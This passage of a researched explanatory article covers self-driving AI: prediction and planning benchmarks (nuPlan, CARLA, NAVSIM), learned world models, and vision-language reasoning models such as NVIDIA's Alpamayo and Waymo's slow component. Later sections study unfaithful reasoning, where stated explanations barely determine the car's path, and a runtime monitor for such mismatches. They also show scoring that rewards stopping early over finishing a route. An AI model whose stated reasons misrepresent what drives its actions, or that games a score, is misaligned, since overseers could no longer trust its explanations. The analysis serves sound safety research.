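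| Waymo, officer hidden from view, 2026 | Retaining an instruction in the scene model | Whether the software lost the instruction or the planner gave it too little weight |
| Avride, Dallas and Austin, 2025–2026 | Planning, and possibly description | What the software had detected before each crash |

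## Prediction and planning when perception is perfect

Crash investigators often cannot tell whether a car failed at perception or at prediction and planning. Researchers can separate these failures in a simulator by giving the planner the true position, size and speed of every object, so that any avoidable crash is a failure of prediction or planning. In these tests, the best planners now handle ordinary simulated traffic very well, but learned planners can still fail badly when a scene differs slightly from those they were trained on.

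### Why prediction differs from detection

A detector locates a car that is already in one place, and an engineer can check the result against a recording. A prediction has no single right answer when the software makes it, because several futures are still possible.

Suppose a self-driving car is on a slip road that ends in six seconds, level with a car in the nearest motorway lane. Over those six seconds, the other driver may slow steadily by 4 metres per second to yield, or speed up by the same amount. Yielding would leave the other car 12 metres behind where it would have been at a constant speed, and speeding up would put it 12 metres ahead. In past recordings, drivers did each half the time.

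Engineers often train a network to minimise the squared error of its forecast. If it forecasts a position x, its average squared error is

½(x − 12)² + ½(x + 12)² = x² + 144

This is smallest when x is 0, so the network forecasts that the other car will stay exactly alongside. No driver takes that path, and the forecast is wrong by 12 metres every time. A planner that relies on it may slow down to merge behind the other car, and half the time the other driver will be slowing down too.

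One remedy is for the network to produce several forecasts and to train only the one closest to what happened. One forecast can then cover yielding and another speeding up. *DriveZero* (2026), a driving system from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses this "winner-takes-all" rule for the car's own candidate paths, which a separate part of the network scores. Forecasts for other drivers also need probabilities, which this rule does not supply.

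Those probabilities depend on what the self-driving car does. Perhaps 80% of drivers yield if it signals early and accelerates, but only 30% if it hesitates. The software therefore has to estimate

P(other driver's path | the scene so far, the car's own path)

for every path it is considering. The other car's current position, by contrast, is the same whatever the self-driving car plans.

Forecasts for several road users must also be consistent with each other. If software gives each of two cars a 50% chance of going first and treats the two outcomes as independent, it assigns a 25% chance to both going first. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes joint measures that score the forecasts for a whole group at once instead of averaging separate scores.

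### Early tests with perfect information

In *Learning by cheating*, an influential early experiment, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a network to drive in the CARLA simulator using a true map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. They called it a privileged agent because no real car has such a map. It learned from about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The researchers then used it to train a second network that had only a forward-facing camera. They could query the first network in any situation the second got into, including ones that never occurred in the recordings of the autopilot.

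The table shows the percentage of routes each network completed within a time limit and without a serious collision, in a town it had not trained on.

| Traffic | True map | Camera, familiar weather | Camera, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Regular | 93–95 | 94 | 62 |
| Dense | 45–46 | 51 | 39 |

In familiar weather, using a camera instead of the true map did not measurably lower the success rate. In new weather, it lowered the rate by about 30 points when traffic was light or absent. Perception caused this drop, since the true map stays the same in any weather. In dense traffic, even the network with the true map failed more than half the time. The autopilot that taught it completed only about 60% of those routes, so some of the failures may come from the autopilot or the simulator.

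Chen and colleagues also trained one network to draw the map from the camera image and another to drive from that map. On an easier test, this pair completed at most 65% of routes, while their main student completed all of them. The drawn maps were quite good on recorded images but became inaccurate when the car reached slightly unfamiliar positions, and the driving network could not handle the errors.

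Waymo had already found that good perception does not make driving easy to learn. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) gave their network the output of a perception system instead of raw sensor data. The network still could not learn to handle complex situations by imitating 30 million examples of human driving. Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it. The researchers had to add artificial examples of collisions and of cars leaving the road.

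*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), also from Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Trained on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, the combined method failed over 38% less often than imitation alone in the most challenging scenarios. Imitation alone already did well in easy ones. The improvement came from changing how the software learned to drive, so failures could be reduced without better perception.

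The next year, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that simple rules could beat learned planners. The tests used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, which gives planners a detailed map and the true positions and speeds of other road users. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100, rewards progress, comfort and safety, and falls to zero for most collisions the car causes.

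The best learned planner scored 72 to 73. A car-following rule more than twenty years old, the Intelligent Driver Model, scored 76 to 77. It sets the car's acceleration to

a(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap it tries to keep. The constant a limits acceleration, and δ controls how early the car eases off as it nears its target speed. If a is 1 m/s² and δ is 4, a car at two-thirds of its target speed accelerates at 0.55 m/s² when the gap is twice s\*, and brakes gently when the gap shrinks to s\*.

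Dauner and colleagues then built a planner that generates 15 versions of this behaviour, using five target speeds and three positions in the lane. It simulates each for four seconds and picks the best, and it scored 92 to 93. The planner assumed that other road users would keep their current speed and direction. Removing this forecast lowered the score only from 92 to 86. If prediction is the hard part of driving, nuPlan's 2023 test captured little of the difficulty.

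### Informed teachers and sensor-based students

Planners with perfect information have since improved. Xiaomi trained DriveRL, the teacher model in *DriveZero*, entirely by reinforcement learning in nuPlan. On a set of difficult scenarios, its best version scored 89 to 91, compared with 65 to 75 for the rule-based planner from 2023.

Two studies from late 2025 make it possible to estimate how much imperfect perception worsens driving in the CARLA simulator. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) trained a planner that receives the true positions of objects. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) trained TransFuser v6, which uses cameras, lidar and radar. Both systems learned by imitating versions of the same hand-written expert, PDM-Lite, which also uses the simulator's true state.

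The table compares them on three tests. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one difficult situation. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of up to about two kilometres. The Town13 test has 20 routes of about 12 kilometres, and neither learned system had been trained in that town.

| Test | Hand-written expert, true positions | Learned planner, true positions | Learned system, sensors |
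|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, routes completed without an infraction (%) | 92.3 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
| Longest6 v2, driving score | 73 | 74.7 | 62 |
| Town13, normalised driving score | 58.5 | 13.4 | 4.0 |

On the short routes, the system with sensors did at least as well as the learned planner with true positions. On Longest6, it scored about 13 points lower. In the new town, most of the loss came from replacing hand-written rules with a learned planner, which lowered the score by 45 points. Replacing true positions with sensors lowered it by another nine points, although that was 70% of the remaining score.

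The last column therefore suggests that imperfect perception harms driving little on familiar roads and more on long or unfamiliar routes. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that systems tested on Bench2Drive have usually been trained in the same towns, and likens this to a driverless service confined to a fixed area. If that comparison holds, the short routes are more relevant to Waymo's established cities, and Town13 to its expansion into new ones.

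The gap between teacher and student also reflects factors other than perception. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to imitation, because small steering errors accumulate and the student has not learned to recover from them. The usual teacher can also react to things no sensor could detect, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. It knows other vehicles' speeds exactly, so it leaves small safety margins that are dangerous for a student with noisy estimates.

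They tested how much this mattered by giving the teacher only information that the student could plausibly sense, and making it drive more cautiously when the student would be uncertain. An older version of the student then scored 34 on Longest6 instead of 23, with the same sensors and network. The teacher's score did not fall. Part of the student's shortfall that seemed to come from imperfect perception had come from teaching it to drive as if its perception were perfect.

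Changing only the sensors gives a cleaner measure of perception's effect. Adding lidar to a camera-only TransFuser v6, while keeping the same small network, raised its Longest6 score from 43 to 52 and its Bench2Drive success rate from 80% to 86%. Better sensing helped even though the planner was far from perfect.

Better planning can help a sensor-based system too. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave UniAD, the 2023 research system, a new way of choosing speed, which raised its driving score on Bench2Drive by 28.5 points, to about 74. But the same method lowered TransFuser v6's score by 2.4 points, so the large gain probably reflects how weak UniAD's original planner was.

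The gap nearly disappears on NAVSIM, a test that uses camera images from real roads. Xiaomi's teacher scored 95.8 using true positions, and its camera-only student scored 95.3. But NAVSIM scores a four-second plan from each recorded scene, so errors have little time to accumulate. On HUGSIM, a fully closed-loop test in reconstructed real scenes, the student averaged 46.6 out of 100, falling from 82 on easy scenes to 28 on extreme ones. *DriveZero* gives no HUGSIM score for the teacher, so the student's low scores could come from perception, planning or both.

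### Unfamiliar obstacles

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how planners handle scenes unlike those in their training. It provides 100 pairs of CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or an unfamiliar object blocking the lane.

These changes reduced PlanT 2.0's combined score from 86.4 to 64.8, although it still received the true position of every object. The score of an older TransFuser, which used a camera and lidar, fell less, from 80.8 to 67.5. On the altered routes, a system that had to detect objects for itself scored slightly higher than one given their true positions.

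PlanT 2.0 had learned to associate traffic cones with changing lanes. When the researchers removed the cones from a roadworks scene but left the large warning sign in the lane, the model's score fell from 100 to zero. It also swerved round a mailbox that was not in its way. When vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road, its score fell by 70%, because it had rarely needed to stop and wait in training. The model was given the obstacles' positions but had not learned the general rule that a car cannot drive through them.

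The sensor-based systems made both planning and perception errors. In one blocked-road scene, TransFuser correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. In another scene, its lidar clearly recorded an obstacle, but the software did not detect it.

Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the hand-written expert to cover the new scenes, and it scored 94.6. This shows that the scenes were solvable, but not that rules generalise better, since the researchers knew which scenes they were writing rules for. PlanT 2.0 is a small network that trains in about six hours on two graphics cards, using recordings with few kinds of obstacle. A company with millions of hours of varied driving data could avoid many of these mistakes. The experiment shows that accurate positions do not guarantee sensible driving, but it is little evidence of how often a robotaxi makes such errors.

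### Adding perception errors on purpose

Researchers can also start with a perfect scene model and add errors to it before it reaches the planner. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. They left perception intact in 8,695 and added errors in the other 9,661.

Five kinds of error significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed objects, blind regions, objects that did not exist, objects shifted in angle, and delays. A sixth, which shifted objects in a straight line, reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly increase collisions. Standard detection scores often omit delay, but a crossing car at 50 km/h moves more than four metres in 0.3 seconds. A position that was accurate when the sensor recorded it may therefore be badly wrong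 by the time the planner uses it.

These results show that planning did not fully compensate for bad perception, at least at this one junction. The size of the effect in real traffic would depend on how often each error occurs and how long it lasts. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an argument that safety tests may not need photorealistic images if they reproduce the important features and probabilities of perception errors. That condition is hard to meet because real misses tend to come in runs, and a test that scattered the same number at random would make the car look much safer than it is.

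### Benchmarks for prediction and simulated drivers

Prediction benchmarks start from recordings in which objects have already been detected and tracked. A common distance score, which Mu and colleagues used on Waymo's recordings, counts only the forecast path closest to the actual one, so it does not measure whether the software rated that path the most likely.

Waymo's simulated-agents challenge is closer to the merging problem, because the software has to control everyone on the road. According to *TerraZero* (2026), the software receives 1.1 seconds of a real recording with up to 128 road users, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The score measures how probable the real behaviour was among those simulations, based on speeds, distances to other objects, collisions and positions on the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that collisions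 count more heavily than ordinary differences in distance.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists 2025 results in which a model called SMART-R1 scored 0.7855. It scored 0.92 for staying on sensible parts of the road and 0.81 for interactions, but only 0.49 for matching real speeds and accelerations. On average, the closest of its simulated futures was 1.3 metres from the real one. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, so a score of 0.79 does not mean that the traffic is 79% realistic. If half of drivers yield at a merge and half speed up, a perfect simulator gives each outcome a probability of only 50%, and this uncertainty lowers its score.

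More realistic driving is also not necessarily safer. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a model trained on 52 days of human driving with one trained mainly by self-play, where a model practises against copies of itself. The human-trained model scored higher for realism (0.755 against 0.725) but collided more often and completed fewer tasks.

Companies need realistic simulated drivers to test their own driving software. George and Dolgov discussed the circularity of this problem in 2024, when Waymo had driven tens of billions of simulated miles. Building a good automated driver requires a good simulator, but a good simulator needs models of how pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers behave, which is much of what the company was trying to learn.

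### What the simulations leave out

Simulated traffic is usually simpler than real traffic. In one nuPlan mode, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the self-driving car does, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video replay. Dauner and colleagues found that this makes other vehicles unrealistically aggressive, because they will drive into a car that was not there in the recording.

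In the other mode, vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model and are too passive, because they respond only to their own speed and the gap ahead. In the merging example, a vehicle would neither open a gap for the self-driving car nor speed up to close one, and these are the two possibilities that make the problem hard.

This affects which skills can improve a test score. Xiaomi's researchers also trained DriveRL by self-play, so that it would encounter vehicles that reacted more naturally. Self-play improved its nuPlan score only slightly, which they attribute to the benchmark's traffic. They still chose the self-play version for real cars and demonstrated it on a crowded city street, but they don't report a crash rate.

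Newer tests vary how the surrounding traffic drives. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests planners against several kinds of simulated driver, including aggressive ones that go faster and overtake more, though these simulated drivers do not always behave as intended.

Scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Suppose a car commits one infraction per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route, and each multiplies the score by 0.7. Finishing the route would score 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 points, but stopping after three kilometres would score 30 × 0.7³, or 10.3. For long routes such as those in Town13, researchers therefore use a score adjusted for distance.

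On NAVSIM, Xiaomi's camera-only student model scored 95.3 and human drivers scored 94.8. The humans lost points almost entirely for making less progress. They had perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while the student scored 99.2 for avoiding collisions. Some of the student's advantage came from moving off where the humans had hesitated. That may be better driving, or the humans may have noticed something the score doesn't measure.

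Tests that compare a planned path with a recorded human one can be even more misleading. Dauner and colleagues built a network that ignored all other road users and used only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route. It matched human paths better than any other planner they tested, scoring 86, but scored only 50 to 54 in closed-loop driving. The planner that drove best in their tests scored 42 for matching human paths. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that some planners that match recordings well also do poorly in newer closed-loop tests using camera images.

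The "perfect perception" in these simulators provides the positions, speeds and types of objects, but not what an officer's wave means or how deep the water on a road is. This may be the most important omission. Many of the failures in Waymo's recalls involved information of that kind. A planner can therefore score above 90 on nuPlan without showing that it can interpret a police traffic break, and a planner that fails at a traffic break might still drive well if other software told it what the scene meant.

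## Whether learned world models and reasoning models supply the missing understanding

Developers have proposed two main ways to get from a list of objects to an understanding of what the scene means. A learned world model predicts how the scene will develop, while a reasoning model describes in words what matters in the scene before choosing a path. Waymo uses both, but no company has yet shown publicly that either makes a driverless car safer.

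### How a world model learns

In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy explained that Tesla builds its neural simulator by inverting its driving data. A driving network receives video and outputs an action. The simulator receives past video and an action, and outputs the video that should come next, so it learns

P(next frames | past frames, the car's action)

Nobody has to label the recorded drives used to train the simulator, because they already show what the cameras saw after each action. Bad driving is useful too, since the simulator has to show what happens after a mistake. Tesla then runs the simulator and the driving network in a loop. The driving network chooses an action, the simulator generates the resulting images for all eight cameras, and the driving network responds to those images. Elluswamy showed one generated drive that lasted six minutes.

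Wayve's GAIA models give engineers more ways to specify a scene. *GAIA-2* (2025) generates matching video for several cameras on British, American and German roads. It compresses each camera's video into a compact code, then predicts how the code will change. Its controls include the car's speed and steering, the weather, the number and type of lanes, and the position and size of other road users (Wayve, *GAIA 2 Technical Report*, 2025). Wayve launched GAIA-3 on 2 December 2025 (MarkLines, *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*). GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), twice as many as GAIA-2, and Wayve trained it on ten times as much data (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International).

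Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general video-generating model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene with a written instruction, rearrange the road users, or make the car drive differently than it did in the recording. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

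### Generated scenes for training and testing

All three companies describe these generators as tools for training and testing their driving software. Waymo also uses the term "world model" for its main driving network, but that network outputs forecasts, maps and paths. A car could in principle run a video generator on board to compare the consequences of several paths before choosing one, but none of the three companies describes its cars doing this.

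Generated scenes are most useful for events that are too rare to record in quantity. Wayve says American drivers crash about once every 535,000 miles and only 0.064% of those crashes involve hitting a tree, or about one every 836 million miles (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International). A generator can produce as many simulated tree crashes as engineers want. Tesla alters recordings so that a vehicle that stayed in its lane instead cuts across the car's path. Waymo can rerun a scene in which its car yielded and test whether it could safely have kept going.

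These tools improve a car's understanding only indirectly. A generator can produce videos of a thousand flooded streets, but the driving network will learn which ones to avoid only if its training rewards depend on how deep the water is. The videos don't come with a true depth, so someone has to supply one. If the depths are wrong, the network will learn to avoid the wrong streets, however realistic the water looks.

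### What a simulator leaves out

Waymo's announcement and Elluswamy's talk offer videos, but no measurements, as evidence that the generated scenes are realistic. Videos that convince people are weak evidence, because a driving network may respond to details that people don't notice. A better test would be to regenerate scenes that a car has already driven and check whether the software brakes in the same places and makes the same mistakes as it did on the road. A company could also test whether training on generated scenes improves real driving by training two versions of its software, one with those scenes and one without, and comparing them on roads that neither has driven.

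Simulators that reconstruct recorded scenes produce images that may become unreliable when the car strays too far from the recorded path. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops self-driving software, uses one such simulator, called AlpaSim. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) excluded any event in which the car had strayed more than four metres from that path, which is only slightly more than the width of a lane. Waymo says its generator remains realistic on completely new routes, but does not give a measurement of how realistic it is.

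A simulator can also omit an entire type of event. Waymo's cars have about one serious-injury crash per 100 million miles. Suppose the simulator omits an event that happens once every 10 million miles, and one in ten of those encounters causes a serious-injury crash. That would double the rate. Simulating more miles would not reveal the problem, because the event never occurs in the simulator.

Waymo says Genie 3 has learned from far more than Waymo's own recordings. A spokeswoman told TTNews that older simulators were limited by the road data a company had collected, and that the new one can produce situations the fleet has never observed. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a cul-de-sac full of floodwater and floating furniture. The model can plausibly simulate how an elephant looks and moves, since ordinary videos show both, but the elephant's lidar reflections are less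 certain because those videos contain no lidar data.

Someone also has to think of an unusual scene, such as the one with the elephant, before requesting it. Unusual objects are fairly easy to list, but many of Waymo's recent failures involved unusual instructions, such as police cars weaving across a freeway to hold traffic back. Even if an engineer requested that scene, the generator might show the police cars correctly but let the drivers behind them overtake. Waymo accepts part of this objection in its list of lessons, writing that driverless miles reveal situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

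### Alpamayo's reasoning in words

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced Alpamayo, a family of openly available driving models. These vision-language-action models take in video and produce both text and a path for the car. NVIDIA (2026) argues that rare situations require a car to reason about cause and effect, especially when its training included nothing similar, and says the models solve complex problems step by step.

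The argument is attractive because many rare scenes consist of familiar parts. A network that has never encountered a mattress in the road next to a parked ambulance may still have learned separately that objects block lanes, that people may step out from behind an ambulance, and that a car can wait for a gap in oncoming traffic. If it can combine these facts, it doesn't need a recording of the whole scene. This would help with Koopman's unfamiliar combinations, but not if the cameras missed the mattress or if one of the parts were unfamiliar.

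*Alpamayo-R1* describes how NVIDIA trained the first version. In the paper's experiments, the model received two seconds of video from two front cameras, the car's recent motion and sometimes its route. It produced a short explanation and a path for about the next six seconds. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict paths from recorded driving, drawn from a collection of 80,000 hours.
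2. It learned to produce reasons from 700,000 video clips. Each label named a driving decision, such as yielding, and the things that had caused it. Other AI models wrote most of the labels. They could cite only causes visible before the decision, so that the driving model would not learn to explain its actions with events that had not happened yet.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded good reasons, paths that matched them, and safe, smooth driving.

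On difficult recorded scenes, the closest of the model's six proposed paths was on average 0.868 metres from the real one. The average was 0.994 metres for a version trained only on paths, and 0.928 metres for a version that named its manoeuvres without giving reasons. Naming the manoeuvres therefore accounted for about half of the 13% reduction in error, and giving reasons accounted for the rest.

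The closed-loop test used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each, in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% without it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA presents this as a 25% reduction, but the difference is less than one scene out of 75, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. A score that counted only the encounters for which the car was responsible barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87. The test is reasonable evidence that reasoning helped the car stay on the road, but not that it helped the car deal with other road users.

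NVIDIA's larger Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and scored 1.50 ± 0.13 in closed-loop driving on 913 scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for its predecessor, so these ranges overlap too (NVIDIA). On recorded scenes, its path error was half a centimetre lower, at 0.911 metres instead of 0.916. Both models reason in words, so the comparison doesn't show how much reasoning contributes.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only network without such reasoning. It has 68 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1. KE:SAI trained it in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, and it outperformed both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. About seven of those hours came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped the network interpret the simulator's images. Even so, the result suggests that good driving in these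 tests depends more on how engineers train a network than on whether it can generate explanations for its driving.

NVIDIA's more recent results also show the value of better training. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduces AlpaGym, in which a model trains by driving in a closed loop instead of only imitating recordings. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that this training improved the closed-loop driving of a small model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, by 48.9% over the best version trained without it. Because the comparison is between training methods, the improvement is not evidence that reasoning in words helps.

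### Waymo's fast and slow components

Waymo pairs its fast perceptual component with a slower vision-language model, which it trained using Google's Gemini. In the company's example of a burning vehicle beside clear lanes, the slow component supplies a warning that may lead the car to turn round or take another route. If the slow component took a second to respond, a car at 50 km/h would travel 14 metres before the warning arrived. That delay would be acceptable for a fire 200 metres away but far too long if a child ran into the road, so the fast component has to handle the child without waiting for the slow one.

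Waymo calls vision-language models "too slow for real-time control". Long explanations make the delay worse. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the model took 29 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card to produce a path without reasoning and 99 milliseconds with a 40-token explanation. At that rate, a 400-token explanation would take 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost ten metres.

One solution is to reason only when necessary. Alpamayo 2 Edge, which NVIDIA designed to run on a car's own computer, skips the explanation in routine driving. A summary on NVIDIA's blog gives its total delay as 160 to 190 milliseconds. Elluswamy said Tesla's network can similarly reason for longer in difficult situations and otherwise produce steering and acceleration directly.

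Recognising difficult scenes is therefore important. If the car's fast system classifies a police traffic break as ordinary slow traffic, the car may never start reasoning about it. The slow component's conclusion also has to influence the planner enough to change how the car drives. Waymo's car in San Antonio had marked the floodwater as a possible hazard and still drove into it.

### Hallucination and spatial errors

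A reasoning model can produce a sensible explanation of a scene that isn't there. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that learning to imitate written reasons doesn't prevent this, because the training doesn't check the words against the images. In one example, the car was approaching construction barriers, but the model described ordinary driving behind a red car on a wet road. After reinforcement learning, it correctly described moving right to avoid the barriers. NVIDIA chose this example, so it shows that reinforcement learning can correct such errors but not how often it does.

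General-purpose models also make mistakes when they analyse driving scenes. To build a test, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft descriptions of which things in a scene affected the car, based on camera images, maps and the positions of other road users. Human reviewers had to change at least one item in 46% of the 3,189 drafts. Each draft contained many statements, so 46% is not the share of individual statements that were wrong.

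Their test distinguishes things that matter now, things that might matter soon, and things that don't matter. Suppose a car is approaching a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crossing and another car parked on the shoulder. The light affects what the car does now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. One of the questions is whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red.

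The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below the 46% or so expected from guessing, given that 83% of the questions had two possible answers and the rest had four. Training a general model to drive reduced its score by 2 to 34 percentage points. Developers use general models because they contain knowledge of more situations than any fleet has recorded, and training them to drive may be removing some of that knowledge.

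Waymo also says that vision-language models don't have enough spatial awareness on their own. NVIDIA's results for Alpamayo 2 Super support this for at least one general model. When the models had to draw boxes around objects they mentioned, Qwen3-VL's boxes had an average overlap of 0.17 with the correct ones. If a box is the right size but shifted sideways, an overlap of 0.17 means it is off by 71% of its width, or about 1.3 metres for a car seen from behind. Alpamayo 2 Super's average overlap was 0.71, which would mean an error of about 30 centimetres for the same car. Training on driving therefore seems to make a model much better at locating objects in an image, even if it can damage other abilities. But the boxes are two-dimensional, so these results don't measure how well either model judges distance.

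### Whether the stated reasons determine the path

If a car's software outputs "slowing for a pedestrian" and the car slows down, the pedestrian may still not be the reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning models for driving, points out that some systems generate the explanation and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the explanation. The two can agree most of the time because both depend on the same images.

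Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the reasons. They took four models, including Alpamayo 1.5, and changed a model's explanation while keeping its camera images the same. For example, they replaced an instruction to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the road was clear. Any change of wording might move the path slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. They measured the effect of the meaning as

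Δ = d(changed meaning) − d(paraphrase)

where d is how far the path moved from the original. If the false statement moved the path by 40 centimetres and the paraphrase moved it by 30, then Δ would be 10 centimetres. In all four models, changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. The researchers also digitally removed objects that three of the models had named in their explanations, then ran those models again. They concluded that the stated reasons are only weakly connected to how the car drives.

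*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) partly contradicts this finding. It used a benchmark called VLADriveBench to edit models' reasoning in the CARLA simulator, and found that reasoning affects the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another model, ORION. Both studies could be right about Alpamayo. Blanking the cameras is an extreme change, so an effect of reasoning that looks small by comparison may still be real, and small changes to a path can accumulate in closed-loop driving.

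It can also be good for the car to ignore its stated reasons. If someone inserts the false statement that the road is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still stop. But then the statement doesn't explain what the car did, and investigators couldn't rely on similar statements after a crash. This weakens NVIDIA's claim that written reasons make driving decisions easier to understand.

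Chembu and colleagues also found that models that answered more questions correctly were not measurably better at adjusting their paths when the researchers described a change to the scene. They compared at most 13 models, though, so they could have missed a modest relationship between the two abilities. Most models either overreacted to the change or kept almost the same path.

Better explanations don't necessarily produce better driving, even during training. The table shows the results as NVIDIA added rewards one at a time in *Alpamayo-R1*. Another AI model graded the explanations out of 5, and a set of rules checked whether each path matched the stated intention.

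| Training | Quality of reasons | Match between reasons and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With a further reward for matching paths | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With a further reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded its driving model only for good reasoning, the model's explanations improved but became less consistent with the path it chose. NVIDIA corrected this by rewarding explanations that matched the path, but close encounters fell most when it rewarded safety directly. Even a perfect match would not show that the reasons determined the path, since a system could choose the path first and then describe it accurately.

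Researchers are trying to make driving models' stated reasons match their driving more closely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trains a driving model with rewards for both accurate paths and faithful reasons. *Drive the Thoughts* studies how to check the match while the car is driving, so that a mismatch can serve as a warning. Such a monitor might detect that a car is accelerating after its software has described stopping, but it would not detect a mistake shared by both outputs, such as a statement that a closed lane is open and a path straight into it.

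### Evidence from driverless service

NVIDIA has little evidence from real roads so far. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a test car drove through complex urban traffic without human intervention, but gives no distance or crash rate. NVIDIA described its early Alpamayo models as teachers for training other software, not as models to run in a car. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reported in January that the company planned to test a robotaxi service with a partner in 2027.

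Waymo has far more driverless experience, but its safety record covers the whole system, and its descriptions of the design do not show how many crashes or wrong turns the vision-language model has prevented. Waymo says the model helps the car interpret an officer's hand signals, for example, yet it recalled its cars in November 2026 partly because of failures at intersections where people direct traffic by hand. We can't tell whether the model misinterpreted those scenes, interpreted them correctly but too late, or did so in time but had too little influence on the car's path. There might also have been many more failures without the model.

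Waymo could measure the benefit by replaying difficult scenes with the slow component switched off and counting how often the car drove worse. It could also compare how often cars with and without the component request remote help. That comparison would be especially informative for questions like the one about the school bus in Austin, which the remote worker answered wrongly.
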